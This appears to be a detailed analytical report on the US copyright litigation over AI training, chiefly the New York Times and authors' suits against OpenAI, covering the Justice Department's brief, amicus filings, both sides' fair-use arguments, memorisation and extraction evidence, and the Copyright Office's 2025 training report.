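Sag agreed with most of the brief, including its rejection of market dilution, but found its separation of training from output "a little bit too categorical". He imagined a developer that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and then releases it to write new stories that closely reproduce J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. Training and output would still be legally distinct acts, but he thought it would be very artificial to claim that the stories are no evidence of the purpose of the copying. In his view, a court should judge each use separately but still consider how the developer handles outputs when it judges the training.

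Sag doubted that OpenAI would mind conceding this, because it trains on a huge and varied collection. The concession is a bigger problem for the government's argument. If outputs can count at all, Stein has to consider how often ChatGPT reproduces articles in ordinary use, which the department had told him he didn't need to do.

Sag developed the point in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which he submitted on 29 October. He argued that a court should judge how transformative training is by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". He conceded that some indirect substitution for an author's expression might count as market harm, and that lawful access to the works might be relevant. He also called licensing impossible at internet scale, a position the department had avoided taking.

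OpenAI immediately used the government's brief. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 October the company published extracts from 20 filings in support of fair use, with the government's last. The list included Sag and Lee. The department had cited Lee's article, and Lee had filed a brief with the law professor Rebecca Tushnet. OpenAI did not mention any filing for the news organisations.

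A fuller list would show less agreement. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the plaintiffs, according to Hendrix, while the law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman supported neither side. Hendrix also lists Sag as neutral, although Sag's arguments mostly favour OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief for the plaintiffs that disputed the government's central premise. It denied that training is transformative and said that OpenAI was wrong to rely on the Anthropic and Meta rulings.

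It is unclear whether the publishers answered the government directly. They filed a 76-page opposition to OpenAI and Microsoft on 23 October. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the filing and mentions no reply to the Justice Department. The publishers did attack positions that the department shares. They argued that copying news to train a chatbot serves the same purpose as publishing it, and that the defendants' own experts had admitted that the models did not need news articles to learn to generalise.

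The Times had also argued in September that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit rather than recent trial rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). This objection has some force against the government's brief, which takes its most striking description of training from the Anthropic ruling, a California decision that does not bind Stein. The objection has less force on market harm, because there the department relied mainly on the Google Books decision, which binds him. The Times's better argument on market harm is that Google showed users only snippets.

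Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, is in a similar dispute with Thomson Reuters before the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. It told the judges about the government's brief, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

### The case since September

On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news organisations all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may give when no important facts are genuinely disputed. The authors sought partial summary judgment in the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). OpenAI asked for oral argument in the authors' case and, in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), on its motion against the news organisations.

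The publishers counted the 10.8 million articles OpenAI took, while OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats for verbatim reproductions and found 24, or about one in 830,000. Neither number refutes the other, because they measure different things. If Stein accepts the government's separation of the stages, OpenAI's count matters only to the claims over outputs. If he follows Sag, it is also some of OpenAI's best evidence on training. A search for verbatim copies would not catch close paraphrases, though, which can also infringe.

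In July, the publishers accused OpenAI of withholding evidence. In September, OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs had cited an important study without disclosing that their lawyers had paid for it. Stein's court granted OpenAI's motion in October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study, according to OpenAI.

The parties filed their oppositions on 23 October. OpenAI again described training on articles as transformative and repeated its count of 24, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers asked Stein not to rule that training is fair use and said the technology companies imagined a world in which they could freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

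Six days later the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither party. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation also argued that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright law at all. If the court accepted this, the publishers' attempt to hold OpenAI liable for collecting their articles would fail before the court considered training.

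| Activity | Justice Department | Wikimedia Foundation | News publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting pages from the web | Takes no position | Not a "use" under copyright law | Infringement |
| Training on them | Fair use | Probably fair use | Not fair use |
| Retrieving pages to answer a user | Does not discuss it | Probably not fair use | Not fair use |

Wikimedia builds machine-learning tools, and its editors use AI to detect vandalism and plagiarism. But chatbots draw readers away from Wikipedia and may reuse its text without following its licence, which requires reusers to give credit and share any adapted text on the same terms. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes Wikimedia's warning that a very restrictive ruling could inhibit useful tools, while a blanket ruling for fair use could lead publishers to close off their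 sites and leave Wikipedia's editors with fewer sources to cite.

Wikimedia told Stein that neither side had explored retrieval deeply. Rijo doubts this, and the publishers had devoted part of their October opposition to retrieval. Wikimedia's brief is more useful as a reminder that a judge can accept the government's whole argument about training and still rule against OpenAI on retrieval, the service that competes most directly with a newspaper's website.

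On 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, and Hendrix lists Wikimedia's among them. The parties' final replies were due the same day under a March schedule that set no hearing date, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported at the time. Stein had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, when Hendrix wrote that the judge would take up the question soon. Stein may decide it for either side, split the question by stage, or find too many facts in dispute and leave the rest to a jury.

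## The AI developers' arguments

OpenAI asked the government for help with copyright nearly eighteen months before the Justice Department backed the company in court. In a comment of 13 March 2025 on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked the government to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI firms, check how much data those firms can get, release more of its own data, and monitor lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

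Lehane's reasons were similar to those Trump and Sacks gave that July. He wrote that models learn from works and do not replicate them, and he called this the "freedom to learn". He warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use everything and American companies lose fair use. He also listed the United States among countries that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute", though OpenAI has sounded more certain about the law in court.

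Google (2025), in a comment sent the same day, asked for "balanced copyright rules", meaning fair use and exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections). It said these rules spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data holders. Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) urged the administration to "clarify" that existing law protects training, according to *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

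| Who asked | Request in March 2025 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weigh in on lawsuits | Filed a brief on OpenAI's side in September 2026 |
| Google | Keep fair use and data mining exceptions | Defended fair use; proposed no new exception |
| Meta | Declare training fair use by executive order | Issued no such order |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Clarify that existing law protects training | Stated this as a belief in March 2026, while acknowledging contrary arguments |

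The Action Plan gave AI developers nothing on copyright, which Georgetown Law called "a surprising snub". *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use debate* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by October 2025 groups on both sides were telling the White House that the courts should settle the question, though at least one organisation wanted the administration to speed up a precedent. Within a year, the government had partly left the question to the courts and partly acted to speed up a precedent.

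The overlap does not prove that the companies wrote the policy, since some legal scholars had argued for fair use long before. But the government did rely on the companies for some of its facts, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's own websites in its brief as evidence that language models help scientists (United States, 2026).

### The legal argument

OpenAI's argument in court has three premises and a conclusion:

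1. Training extracts patterns of language and facts about the world.
2. Copyright does not protect those patterns or facts.
3. Readers never see the copies that a developer makes for training.
4. Training therefore has a different purpose from the works and replaces none of them.

OpenAI defended this reasoning in two briefs on 4 September 2026. It answered the authors in one (OpenAI, 2026) and argued against the news organisations in the other, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (OpenAI, 2026).

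To support the first premise, OpenAI described how it tests its models. It measures how well a model predicts the next word in text that was kept out of its training data. A model that had only memorised its training data would do badly. This is good evidence of what OpenAI was trying to build, but weaker evidence of what the models contain, because a model can learn general patterns and also memorise some passages. OpenAI told the court that a model "does not store any particular excerpt" during training. A few pages later, it explained that a model may memorise an often-quoted passage because the training process doesn't distinguish a common idiom from a famous line in a novel.

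OpenAI has therefore removed duplicate passages from its training data since at least 2019. It also trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and uses a filter to check answers against a list of the passages most likely to reappear. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the 212 books in the authors' case and found 14 matches, the longest 122 words. The authors' side found 31 matches in 108 million conversations. The 108 million figure equals those 20 million plus the 88 million older conversations that the court ordered OpenAI to produce, so it probably includes some from before OpenAI installed its filter. If so, the filter cannot be the only reason that matches are rare.

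The plaintiffs' experts got more text by deliberately trying to extract it. One sent the models over 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of them passages from the books with an instruction to continue, and succeeded 0.53 percent of the time. His longest extract was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 percent of the novel. In the news cases, experts used more than 250 million prompts and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, though that may still be a large number because there were millions of articles. OpenAI replied that no ordinary user would do this. That is a fair answer to the charge that people use ChatGPT to read articles for free, but it doesn't address the charge that the weights contain copies, because they could contain copies even if no user ever asked for them.

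The second premise is strongest for news. OpenAI wrote that "nobody owns facts, just as nobody owns language, grammar, or style." It noted that Judge Stein had already rejected a claim that ChatGPT infringes copyright by summarising the facts in articles. Some of the works at issue, such as sports results from 1941 and a list of Colorado snow totals, have hardly any protected expression.

OpenAI did not dispute that the authors' books, most of which are novels, are creative, but said it had copied them only to reach the unprotected material inside. It relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a federal appeals court let the video game company Accolade copy Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. The precedent helps AI developers because they must copy protected sentences to get at unprotected patterns. But Accolade needed Sega's code in particular, while an AI developer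 can get the patterns of English from other books.

On the third premise, OpenAI compared itself with Google, which won the Google Books case even though the plaintiffs' experts had pieced together 16 percent of a book from its snippets. When the news organisations' experts extracted any text from an article, they recovered on average less than 4.4 percent of it.

OpenAI hired economists to show that its models do not replace books or news sites. Gregory Leonard compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no statistically significant difference in their trends. Avi Goldfarb studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not affect their visits to the news sites. OpenAI said the plaintiffs had criticised both studies without producing measurements of their own.

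Leonard's result is less reassuring for little-known writers. The plaintiffs include John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, whose readers would probably not settle for a book by another author. Leonard also left out some books because they sold too few copies. Yet the plaintiffs want to represent a much larger class of writers, many of whom presumably sell far fewer copies.

OpenAI and the Justice Department both argue, as a fallback, that authors' losses to new books that copy nothing would not count as harm under the law, however many such books there are. Even if they are right, a large number of machine-written books could still hurt authors.

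OpenAI argued that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular. Every fair use costs the owner a fee that the user might have paid, so if that loss counted as harm, almost no use would be fair.

### The policy arguments

Developers also make policy arguments about what would happen if they lost. The most common is that there are too many copyright owners to negotiate with. OpenAI told Stein that its models need hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words, and that negotiating for one book, or even a group of books, would cost far more than the books add. However, if a single book adds almost nothing, a developer could leave out authors who object with little loss. The argument is therefore stronger against a duty to license everything than against letting owners opt out. OpenAI dislikes opt-outs too. Lehane complained that the European Union's version makes the supply of data unpredictable,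 especially for "smaller, newer entrants with limited budgets".

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, mainly argues that requiring permission would favour large companies. Perault (2026) wrote in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, an essay for the firm, that large companies can afford lawyers and custom deals with powerful publishers, while start-ups cannot. He added that researchers and archives would suffer too. Google made a similar case for scientists, who use AI to search published papers for new hypotheses. A researcher who wants to analyse a million papers deserves more sympathy than a company selling subscriptions, but a court could protect the researcher alone.

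OpenAI emphasized national security to the White House. Lehane wrote that China probably already has access to all the same data and will not respect other countries' copyright rules. OpenAI's brief against the authors does not mention China, but the Justice Department raised the subject in court.

In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025) told the White House that the government "must be ready to act" if the courts ruled against fair use.

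### Twenty filings with different motives

On 30 October, OpenAI quoted a selection of 20 filings. Harfield (2026), in *Majority of … Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*, counted 52 amicus briefs and found that most backed the plaintiffs. She was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which had filed one of the briefs. But OpenAI's supporters are not all technology companies.

Some of the developers' supporters have an obvious commercial interest, including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The association called training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", Rijo reports. Other supporters are individuals, including the comedian Sarah Rose Siskind and the composer Michael Wall.

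Two library associations filed jointly with the American Council of the Blind and two technology trade groups. Libraries want to protect their own users as well as AI. In *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025), the Library Copyright Alliance asked that courts treat copying for AI as fair use and that nobody enforce licence terms that take fair use away. Without the second rule, a publisher could use a database contract to forbid analysis that copyright law allows. Blind readers also have an interest in broad fair use, because courts have relied on it to permit services for people who cannot read print.

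The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want to share their work widely, opposes the Authors Guild's side of the case. It fears that courts would apply the market dilution argument beyond AI. "A legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it," the group told the court, as quoted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). If competition from a lawful new work counts as harm, it might one day also be held against an author who borrows from older books.

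The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Public Knowledge also filed. Garcia (2025) describes Public Knowledge's aims as free expression, consumer rights and preventing monopolies in digital markets. A group with those aims could want a fair use rule that students, critics and small companies can rely on, even if it has no particular reason to want OpenAI to prosper. The law professors on the list likewise defended a doctrine that matters well beyond this case.

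### Where supporters disagree

The developers do not agree on pirated books. OpenAI used books from the pirate library Library Genesis to train its early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but said the later models in the case did not use that source. It argued that downloading and training were a single use, because it downloaded the books only to train on them. The judge in the Meta case had accepted similar reasoning. OpenAI argued that its situation differed from the one in the Anthropic ruling because Anthropic had wanted to keep a general library.

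Perault defends a narrower freedom, to learn from what one can lawfully access, and says developers should not get around paywalls. Sag's position is between the two. He agrees with OpenAI that acquiring a work is not a separate use, but would let a court consider unsavoury sources under the fourth fair use factor.

OpenAI's argument about piracy is also hard to reconcile with its treatment of outputs. It wants the court to judge a download by its ultimate purpose, which is training. But the ultimate purpose of training is to make a product that answers users, and OpenAI says any claim that a particular answer infringes needs a separate analysis. The two cases may differ, since a download has no use until somebody trains on it, while an answer can infringe by itself. Still, a judge who considers the model when assessing the download may also see reason to consider the model's answers.

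They are less clearly divided over fetching web pages. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's browsing is fair use because it collects facts, limits how many words it takes from any one source, and gives links. It said more than 96 percent of the copies the publishers complain of were only short extracts in search results. Perault also thinks people should be free to have AI summarise pages they can lawfully read. OpenAI's list does not include the Wikimedia Foundation, which sides with OpenAI on training but not on retrieval.

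OpenAI told Stein that more than 95 percent of the Times's works in the case predate November 2015 and that two-thirds predate 1981, so they could hardly compete with today's news. This is some of OpenAI's best evidence on training, but it doesn't help defend browsing, which can retrieve today's news.

OpenAI's second defence of browsing was that the Times had permitted it by staying silent. OpenAI had published instructions for blocking its crawler through robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may fetch from a website, and the Times waited nearly a year to use them. Even if Stein agrees, the defence covers only copies made before a publisher blocked the crawler. Perault describes robots.txt as a voluntary standard that developers can choose to respect, which makes it a less convincing source of consent.

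The developers' own licences are harder to reconcile with their arguments. OpenAI denies that it needs permission to train, but it lists partnerships with more than 20 publications. In its brief against the authors, it predicted that they would cite such deals as proof of a licensing market, said that the deals changed nothing, and promised to address the point "in due course".

Supporters of the developers' position have offered explanations for why developers buy licences. Perault says that developers pay for material that is not publicly available, and for the right to display long extracts or full-resolution photographs. Sag argues that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not establish a broader market for permission to train. Both accounts are plausible, but they depend on what each contract covers. A deal in which a developer paid separately to train on articles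 anyone could read online would be hard to reconcile with either account.

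## The rights holders' arguments

In March 2025, more than 400 actors, directors, musicians and executives responded to OpenAI and Google in an open letter to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The signatories included Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett and Guillermo del Toro, as Mouriquand reported in *More than 400 artists send letter to Trump* (2025). Bryn Mooser and Natasha Lyonne, co-founders of the company Asteria Film, led the effort to circulate the letter, according to MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws*.

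In a passage quoted by Fox News, the signatories accused AI companies of "asking to undermine this economic and cultural strength by weakening copyright protections". OpenAI and Google would have disputed the word "weakening", since they presented most of what they wanted as existing law. But according to Broadcast, they argued that US law either allows training without permission or payment or should allow it. The letter was a fair answer to the claim that the law should allow it.

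Trade associations also sent comments. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 publishers, asked for voluntary licensing and "appropriate transparency", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. DMLA, a group for companies that license images, objected to any new policy that would make creators "essentially subsidize" generative AI. In October 2025 the Copyright Alliance (2025) told the government that its members had embraced licensing, and that undermining it would be "the real hindrance to AI innovation".

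Most of these groups wanted the government to leave the law alone. One statement in a U.S. Senate hearing record warned Congress and the administration not to put a "thumb on the scale against rights holders". The Justice Department's brief of September 2026 did roughly what the statement warned against. The news organisations suing OpenAI replied on 28 September with a 21-page response saying the brief deserved "no weight at all", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). They objected that the department had filed before the parties put their evidence before the court, and that it had not engaged with the Copyright Office's report. Both complaints are reasonable. Their claim that the department had departed from the March 2026 framework is less convincing, because the White House had offered in that document to help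 owners bargain as a group but had also said that training was lawful.

### Training and the finished product

The Copyright Alliance dislikes the word "training", which it calls a euphemism for copying. It explained why in an April 2025 brief against Meta, arguing that courts look past an intermediate step to the ultimate purpose of a use (Copyright Alliance, 2025). When a search engine shrank photographs into thumbnails, for instance, the judges considered why it displayed the thumbnails, not why it shrank the pictures. The Alliance repeated many of the brief's arguments in its brief to Judge Stein on 29 October 2026.

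The Alliance's best authority for this is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), because it is a Second Circuit decision and binds Stein. An employee of the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for his files, and the company defended the copying as research. The judges replied that, by that reasoning, a newspaper could fill its shelves with photocopied books on journalism because its business is news reporting. On this view, "training" is too general a label to excuse the copying, and a court has to ask what the model is for.

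The news publishers argued in their opposition of 23 October, as PayAuthors summarises it, that training and retrieval both serve the same purpose as the articles, which is to deliver news to readers. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other publishing groups made a broader argument in an August brief in a suit over models from the company Databricks. They wrote that books, news and language models all communicate content that "informs, educates, and entertains".

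That description would fit almost any text. The publishers had a much better example in StoryWriter, a Databricks model built to read and write long works of fiction. A novelist can easily say that StoryWriter has the same purpose as her novels. The same claim is harder to make about a general chatbot, which may be used mostly for emails and computer code.

According to Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, developers start from the premise that a machine learns only information that copyright does not protect. The Association of American Publishers disputes this, arguing that an author's choice and ordering of words is protected expression and is exactly what developers want when they train a model on the "structure of language". The association is right about individual sentences, but it doesn't follow that anyone owns the patterns common to millions of them.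 Its argument is therefore strongest where a model has memorised particular passages.

### Why these works?

Rights holders say that since *Warhol* a developer has needed a reason for copying, and that building a new technology is not enough. The Supreme Court wrote in that case that a commercial use very similar to the original's typical use needs a "particularly compelling justification". The book publishers argued that wanting a vast and varied collection of text does not justify taking any particular book. The news publishers point out that the defendants' experts admitted the models could generalise without news.

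The Copyright Alliance also argues that *Warhol* makes older fair use decisions "inherently suspect". It says that between 1994 and 2023 a finding of transformative use nearly always decided the case, whereas *Warhol* made that finding only one part of the first factor. It cites a study by the law professor Neil Netanel in which defendants won every decision from 2006 to 2010 where the court found the use transformative. As a trial judge in Manhattan, Stein cannot set aside the Google Books decision on this ground. *Warhol* did not overrule it, so he has to follow it until a higher court says otherwise.

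### Whole works, licences and the burden of proof

The news publishers object that OpenAI copied their articles whole, and they want statutory damages for each article. Developers reply that Google copied whole books too. The Association of American Publishers accepts this but notes that Google built controls that kept readers from seeing more than short excerpts. It said Databricks lacked the necessary controls. This argument is weaker against OpenAI, which filters its answers for known passages, though nobody has shown that the filter catches everything.

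The publishers also rely on *Texaco* to argue that lost licence fees count as market harm. In that case, the Second Circuit held that courts may consider harm to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". OpenAI objects that counting lost fees is circular. The publishers reply that circularity is a problem only when the market is theoretical, and that AI companies already buy licences from publishers. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases did not accept that argument, but those were California rulings. *Texaco* is binding in New York, so this may be the rights holders' best legal point before Stein. They would still need to show that the deals cover training and not just access to an archive or permission to display articles.

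Both groups of publishers argue that the developer has to prove its case, because fair use is a defence. OpenAI has criticised the plaintiffs for producing no measurements of their own to counter its economists' studies. But if OpenAI has the burden of proof on market harm, the plaintiffs can win by showing that those studies are inadequate. Under *Campbell*, the court also considers what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread", so evidence about ChatGPT alone may not be enough.

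The book publishers argue that a wide range of harms should count. They say Databricks confuses the test for infringement with the test for fair use when it argues that an output matters only if it closely resembles the original. The Justice Department made much the same argument as Databricks five days later. The publishers also count market dilution as a harm, though its legal standing is disputed, and complain that cheap AI imitations are crowding online bookshops.

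### "Opt out"

OpenAI told Stein that the Times had permitted its crawler by failing to block it. The news publishers replied that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, because the Copyright Act requires the owner's permission first, and an owner who says nothing has not given it. They added that they had in fact objected, in their terms of use, by blocking bots and finally by suing.

Rights holders object that an opt-out system makes millions of owners watch for each new developer. They think the developer, as the party that wants the copies, should have to find the owners and get permission. A publisher can block a crawler only after learning that it exists, and blocking it does not affect articles already collected or copies on other people's websites. No website setting would help a novelist whose book is in a pirate library. The book publishers also cite a 2005 appeals court decision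 that leaves it to authors to choose how to promote their work.

This is a good answer to the claim of implied permission, but not to a claim of fair use, which requires no permission. If training is fair use, a publisher's objection makes little difference to its position, even if it objected from the start.

### Telling the precedents apart

The Copyright Alliance gave four reasons why the Google Books case should not protect Meta:

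- Google's search tool helped readers find books, while a language model can write something to read instead.
- Google used the information in books, while a developer also uses their expression.
- Google scanned legitimate copies, while the plaintiffs had evidence that Meta took books from pirate sites.
- The court found no market for licensing books to search engines, while AI developers already pay for text.

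The Alliance thought any one of these reasons would probably be enough, because the Second Circuit had said that the Google case itself "tests the boundaries of fair use". The contrast between finding a book and writing a substitute for it is the most persuasive, because it follows the Second Circuit's reasoning about snippets. The second reason assumes much of what a court has to decide, since developers deny that they use expression in the relevant sense. The third helps authors whose books came from pirate libraries but does little for a newspaper whose articles were free to read online.

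In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), courts allowed search engines to show small copies of photographs because the copies worked as pointers and did not "supplant the need for the originals". A chatbot that corrects the grammar in a letter does not replace anyone's article either, but one that answers a question about the council's vote may leave the reader with no reason to visit the newspaper.

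Rights holders dismiss *Google v. Oracle* as a case about functional computer code. The Supreme Court noted in that case that programs differ from books and films because they nearly always serve functional purposes. The Alliance also cites the federal government's brief in the *Warhol* case. There the government told the Supreme Court that the Warhol foundation's reliance on the Oracle decision was "misplaced" because that decision depended mainly on the nature of code. In September 2026 the Justice Department used the same decision to defend copying news articles. The earlier brief came from a different administration and concerned a photograph, so it doesn't settle the question, but Stein could fairly ask the department to explain the change.

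The Alliance treats the older cases about reverse engineering software in the same way. It noted that the court in *Sega v. Accolade* gave Sega's code less protection than "more traditional literary works". The trial judge who ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross in 2025 also thought the code cases were a poor guide to copying written words.

### Paying for text as well as chips

On policy, rights holders argue that developers should pay for text as they do for chips, electricity and engineers. The news publishers told Stein that licence fees would be small beside developers' other spending. The Association of American Publishers pointed to a $188 billion valuation for Databricks and a target valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic. A valuation is investors' estimate of a company's worth, not money it can spend on licences, but a high one makes it harder for a developer to argue that it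 can't afford them. The association also quoted the judge in the Meta case, who ruled for Meta but expected that companies that truly need copyrighted works for training would find a way to pay the owners.

Rights holders also argue that training on their work without payment will damage AI itself. If writers and publishers earn less, they will produce less, and future models will have to learn from text generated by other models. Each developer would prefer its rivals to pay for new work while it copies the results for free, so there is a real case for requiring payment by law. The argument applies much better to future reporting than to the archives in the New York case. An article from 1975 already exists whether or not a developer pays for it, although a publisher might spend the money on new ones.

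The industry's argument to Congress and the White House that AI cannot flourish without professional writing is also hard to reconcile with the news publishers' legal case. To show that the copying wasn't justified, the publishers want Stein to accept that the models didn't need their articles. Both claims could be true if models can learn grammar without news but benefit from it for accuracy and recent events. In that case, though, a licence to train on old articles may not be worth much.

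Finally, rights holders respond to the administration's talk of competing with China by presenting their industries as a national asset. Most of their figures come from those industries.

| Figure | Source | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million jobs and $229 billion in annual wages in arts and entertainment | The March 2025 open letter | Its signatories work in the industry |
| More than $2 trillion of US output in 2023 | A report for the International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition of copyright trade groups | Covers all copyright industries, including software |
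| $33.4 billion in publishing revenue in 2025 | Association of American Publishers | A trade group's count of its own industry |
| $7.47 billion AI training data market, rising to $52.4 billion in a decade | Business Research Insights, a market research firm | Covers data for cars, hospitals and banks as well as text |

The book publishers described the last figure as the value of the market for training licences, but the title of the underlying report refers to training datasets of every kind, so licences for books and journalism can be only part of it. The other figures show that the industries are large, but they don't measure harm from AI, because an industry of any size could lose very little or nearly everything from training.

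### What they want

Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, counted 26 briefs for the plaintiffs in the New York case, 18 for the defendants and eight for neither. The plaintiffs' share was half, slightly short of the majority that the Copyright Alliance had announced. Hendrix reports that the film-maker Ken Burns, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the record labels' trade group backed the plaintiffs. These supporters agree that developers should not copy without permission, but not on what should happen next.

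Few of these organisations ask for training to end. Their strongest demand is for consent, which would let an owner refuse whatever the price. The international association of scientific and medical publishers, which joined the August brief, wants developers to use its members' work only with "authorization, compensation, and attribution". The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs have asked Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating books and copying them for training. A writer who wants nothing to do with AI needs the right to refuse, which a scheme that only paid her a fee would not give her.

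Others mainly want a working market for licences. Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, filed a joint brief with the Human Consent Foundation. The agency said it favoured no outcome but argued that training licences are workable. Blanchett, who had signed the 2025 letter, and the director Steven Soderbergh joined the brief. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that four publishing and authors' groups that backed music publishers in a suit against Anthropic called licensing partnerships "clearly in the public's interest".

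Disclosure matters most to people who can't afford to sue. The Times has used its lawsuit to obtain millions of ChatGPT logs. A freelance photographer has no such way to find out whether a developer copied her pictures, and she can't refuse or charge for a use she doesn't know about. The News/Media Alliance asked the White House for both transparency and licensing, but smaller owners probably need transparency first.

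Some rights holders have already licensed their work to AI companies. The Times signed a deal with Amazon in May 2025 while it was suing OpenAI, and Universal Music and Warner Music have made agreements with Stability AI. A ruling that developers can train on copyrighted work without paying would weaken these companies' position when their deals come up for renewal. They would also benefit from a licensing system, since developers will approach the owners of large catalogues first.

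Writers are less certain to benefit from licensing. The Association of American Publishers says publishers use licensing revenue to pay authors and invest in new work. How much an author receives depends on her contract, and a publisher that owns the right to license her book may accept an offer she would have turned down.

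## The Copyright Office's report and the dispute over its head

Rights holders had some support from the Copyright Office, which had spent about twenty months studying AI training. Its conclusions differed sharply from those the White House and the Justice Department later reached. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, has been fighting to keep her job since the day after her office released its conclusions.

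In August 2023 the Office asked the public how developers collect works, how fair use applies and what licences exist. It received more than 10,000 comments, most of which touched on training. Part 1 of the resulting study covered digital replicas of people, and part 2 addressed when copyright protects AI output.

The U.S. Copyright Office released Part 3 of its report, on training, on 9 May 2025. It called the 108-page document a "pre-publication version", released in response to requests from members of Congress and others. The Office promised a final version "in the near future", expected no substantive changes, and declined to give an opinion on any particular lawsuit.

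### When training is transformative

Like the Justice Department sixteen months later, the Office read *Warhol* to mean that courts should consider each use of a work separately. But it added that "compiling a dataset or training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose", so a court must also ask what the developer is building. Much of the disagreement between the Office and the Department follows from that sentence. Both cite the Google Books case, where the judges considered each use separately but took the purpose of the scanning into account when they judged it.

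The Office expected that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative". It asked readers to compare copies of *The Big Sleep*, Raymond Chandler's detective novel, with a model that can translate emails and correct grammar. How transformative the training is would still depend on what the model does and how its developer deploys it. The U.S. Copyright Office gave examples across the range:

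| Purpose of the copying | The Office's view |
|---|---|
| Moderating online content with a model trained on posts, articles and books | Among the most transformative uses |
| Removing distortion from sound recordings | More transformative than generating new recordings |
| Generating new recordings with a model trained on recordings | At best modestly transformative |
| Retrieving news articles in order to summarise them | Less likely to be transformative |
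| Generating characters from an animated series with a model trained on that series | Hard to see as transformative, unless for comment or parody |

Under the Copyright Office's approach, a developer can strengthen its fair use case after training. If its chatbot reliably refuses to recite books, it is less able to serve the same purpose as the books, so the Office would treat the training as more transformative. The Justice Department thinks a chatbot's answers should not count for or against the training.

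The Office rejected two arguments that developers often make. The first is that training is "non-expressive" because it only analyses statistics. The Office replied that language models absorb how authors choose and arrange words across whole documents, and that this is the essence of written expression. This shows that developers use expression as an input, but not that a model keeps any one author's expression, which the Office treated as a separate question about memorisation.

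The other argument is that a model learns as a person does. The Office answered that fair use wouldn't let a student copy every book in a library for her own education; she would have to buy or borrow them. It added that people remember books imperfectly, while a developer makes perfect copies and ends up with a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. Trump made the learning argument in his speech eleven weeks later without addressing either objection.

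The Office judged whether a use was commercial by the activity, not the type of organisation. A company that trains a model for a research paper and gives the weights away might not be engaged in commercial use, while a charity that sells subscriptions to a model would be. This matters because rights holders complained of "data laundering", in which a company funds a non-profit to assemble a collection and then trains its own product on it. The Office thought courts should examine the financial ties between the two.

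### Pirated sources and complete copies

The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that knowingly training on pirated works "should weigh against fair use without being determinative". The Supreme Court has doubted whether a copier's bad faith matters at all, but the Office said the cases where courts raised that doubt were different, because the copiers had merely gone ahead after the owner refused permission. Someone who uses a pirate library also bypasses the owner's right to control access, which the Office said owners keep even against people who want to make fair use of the work.

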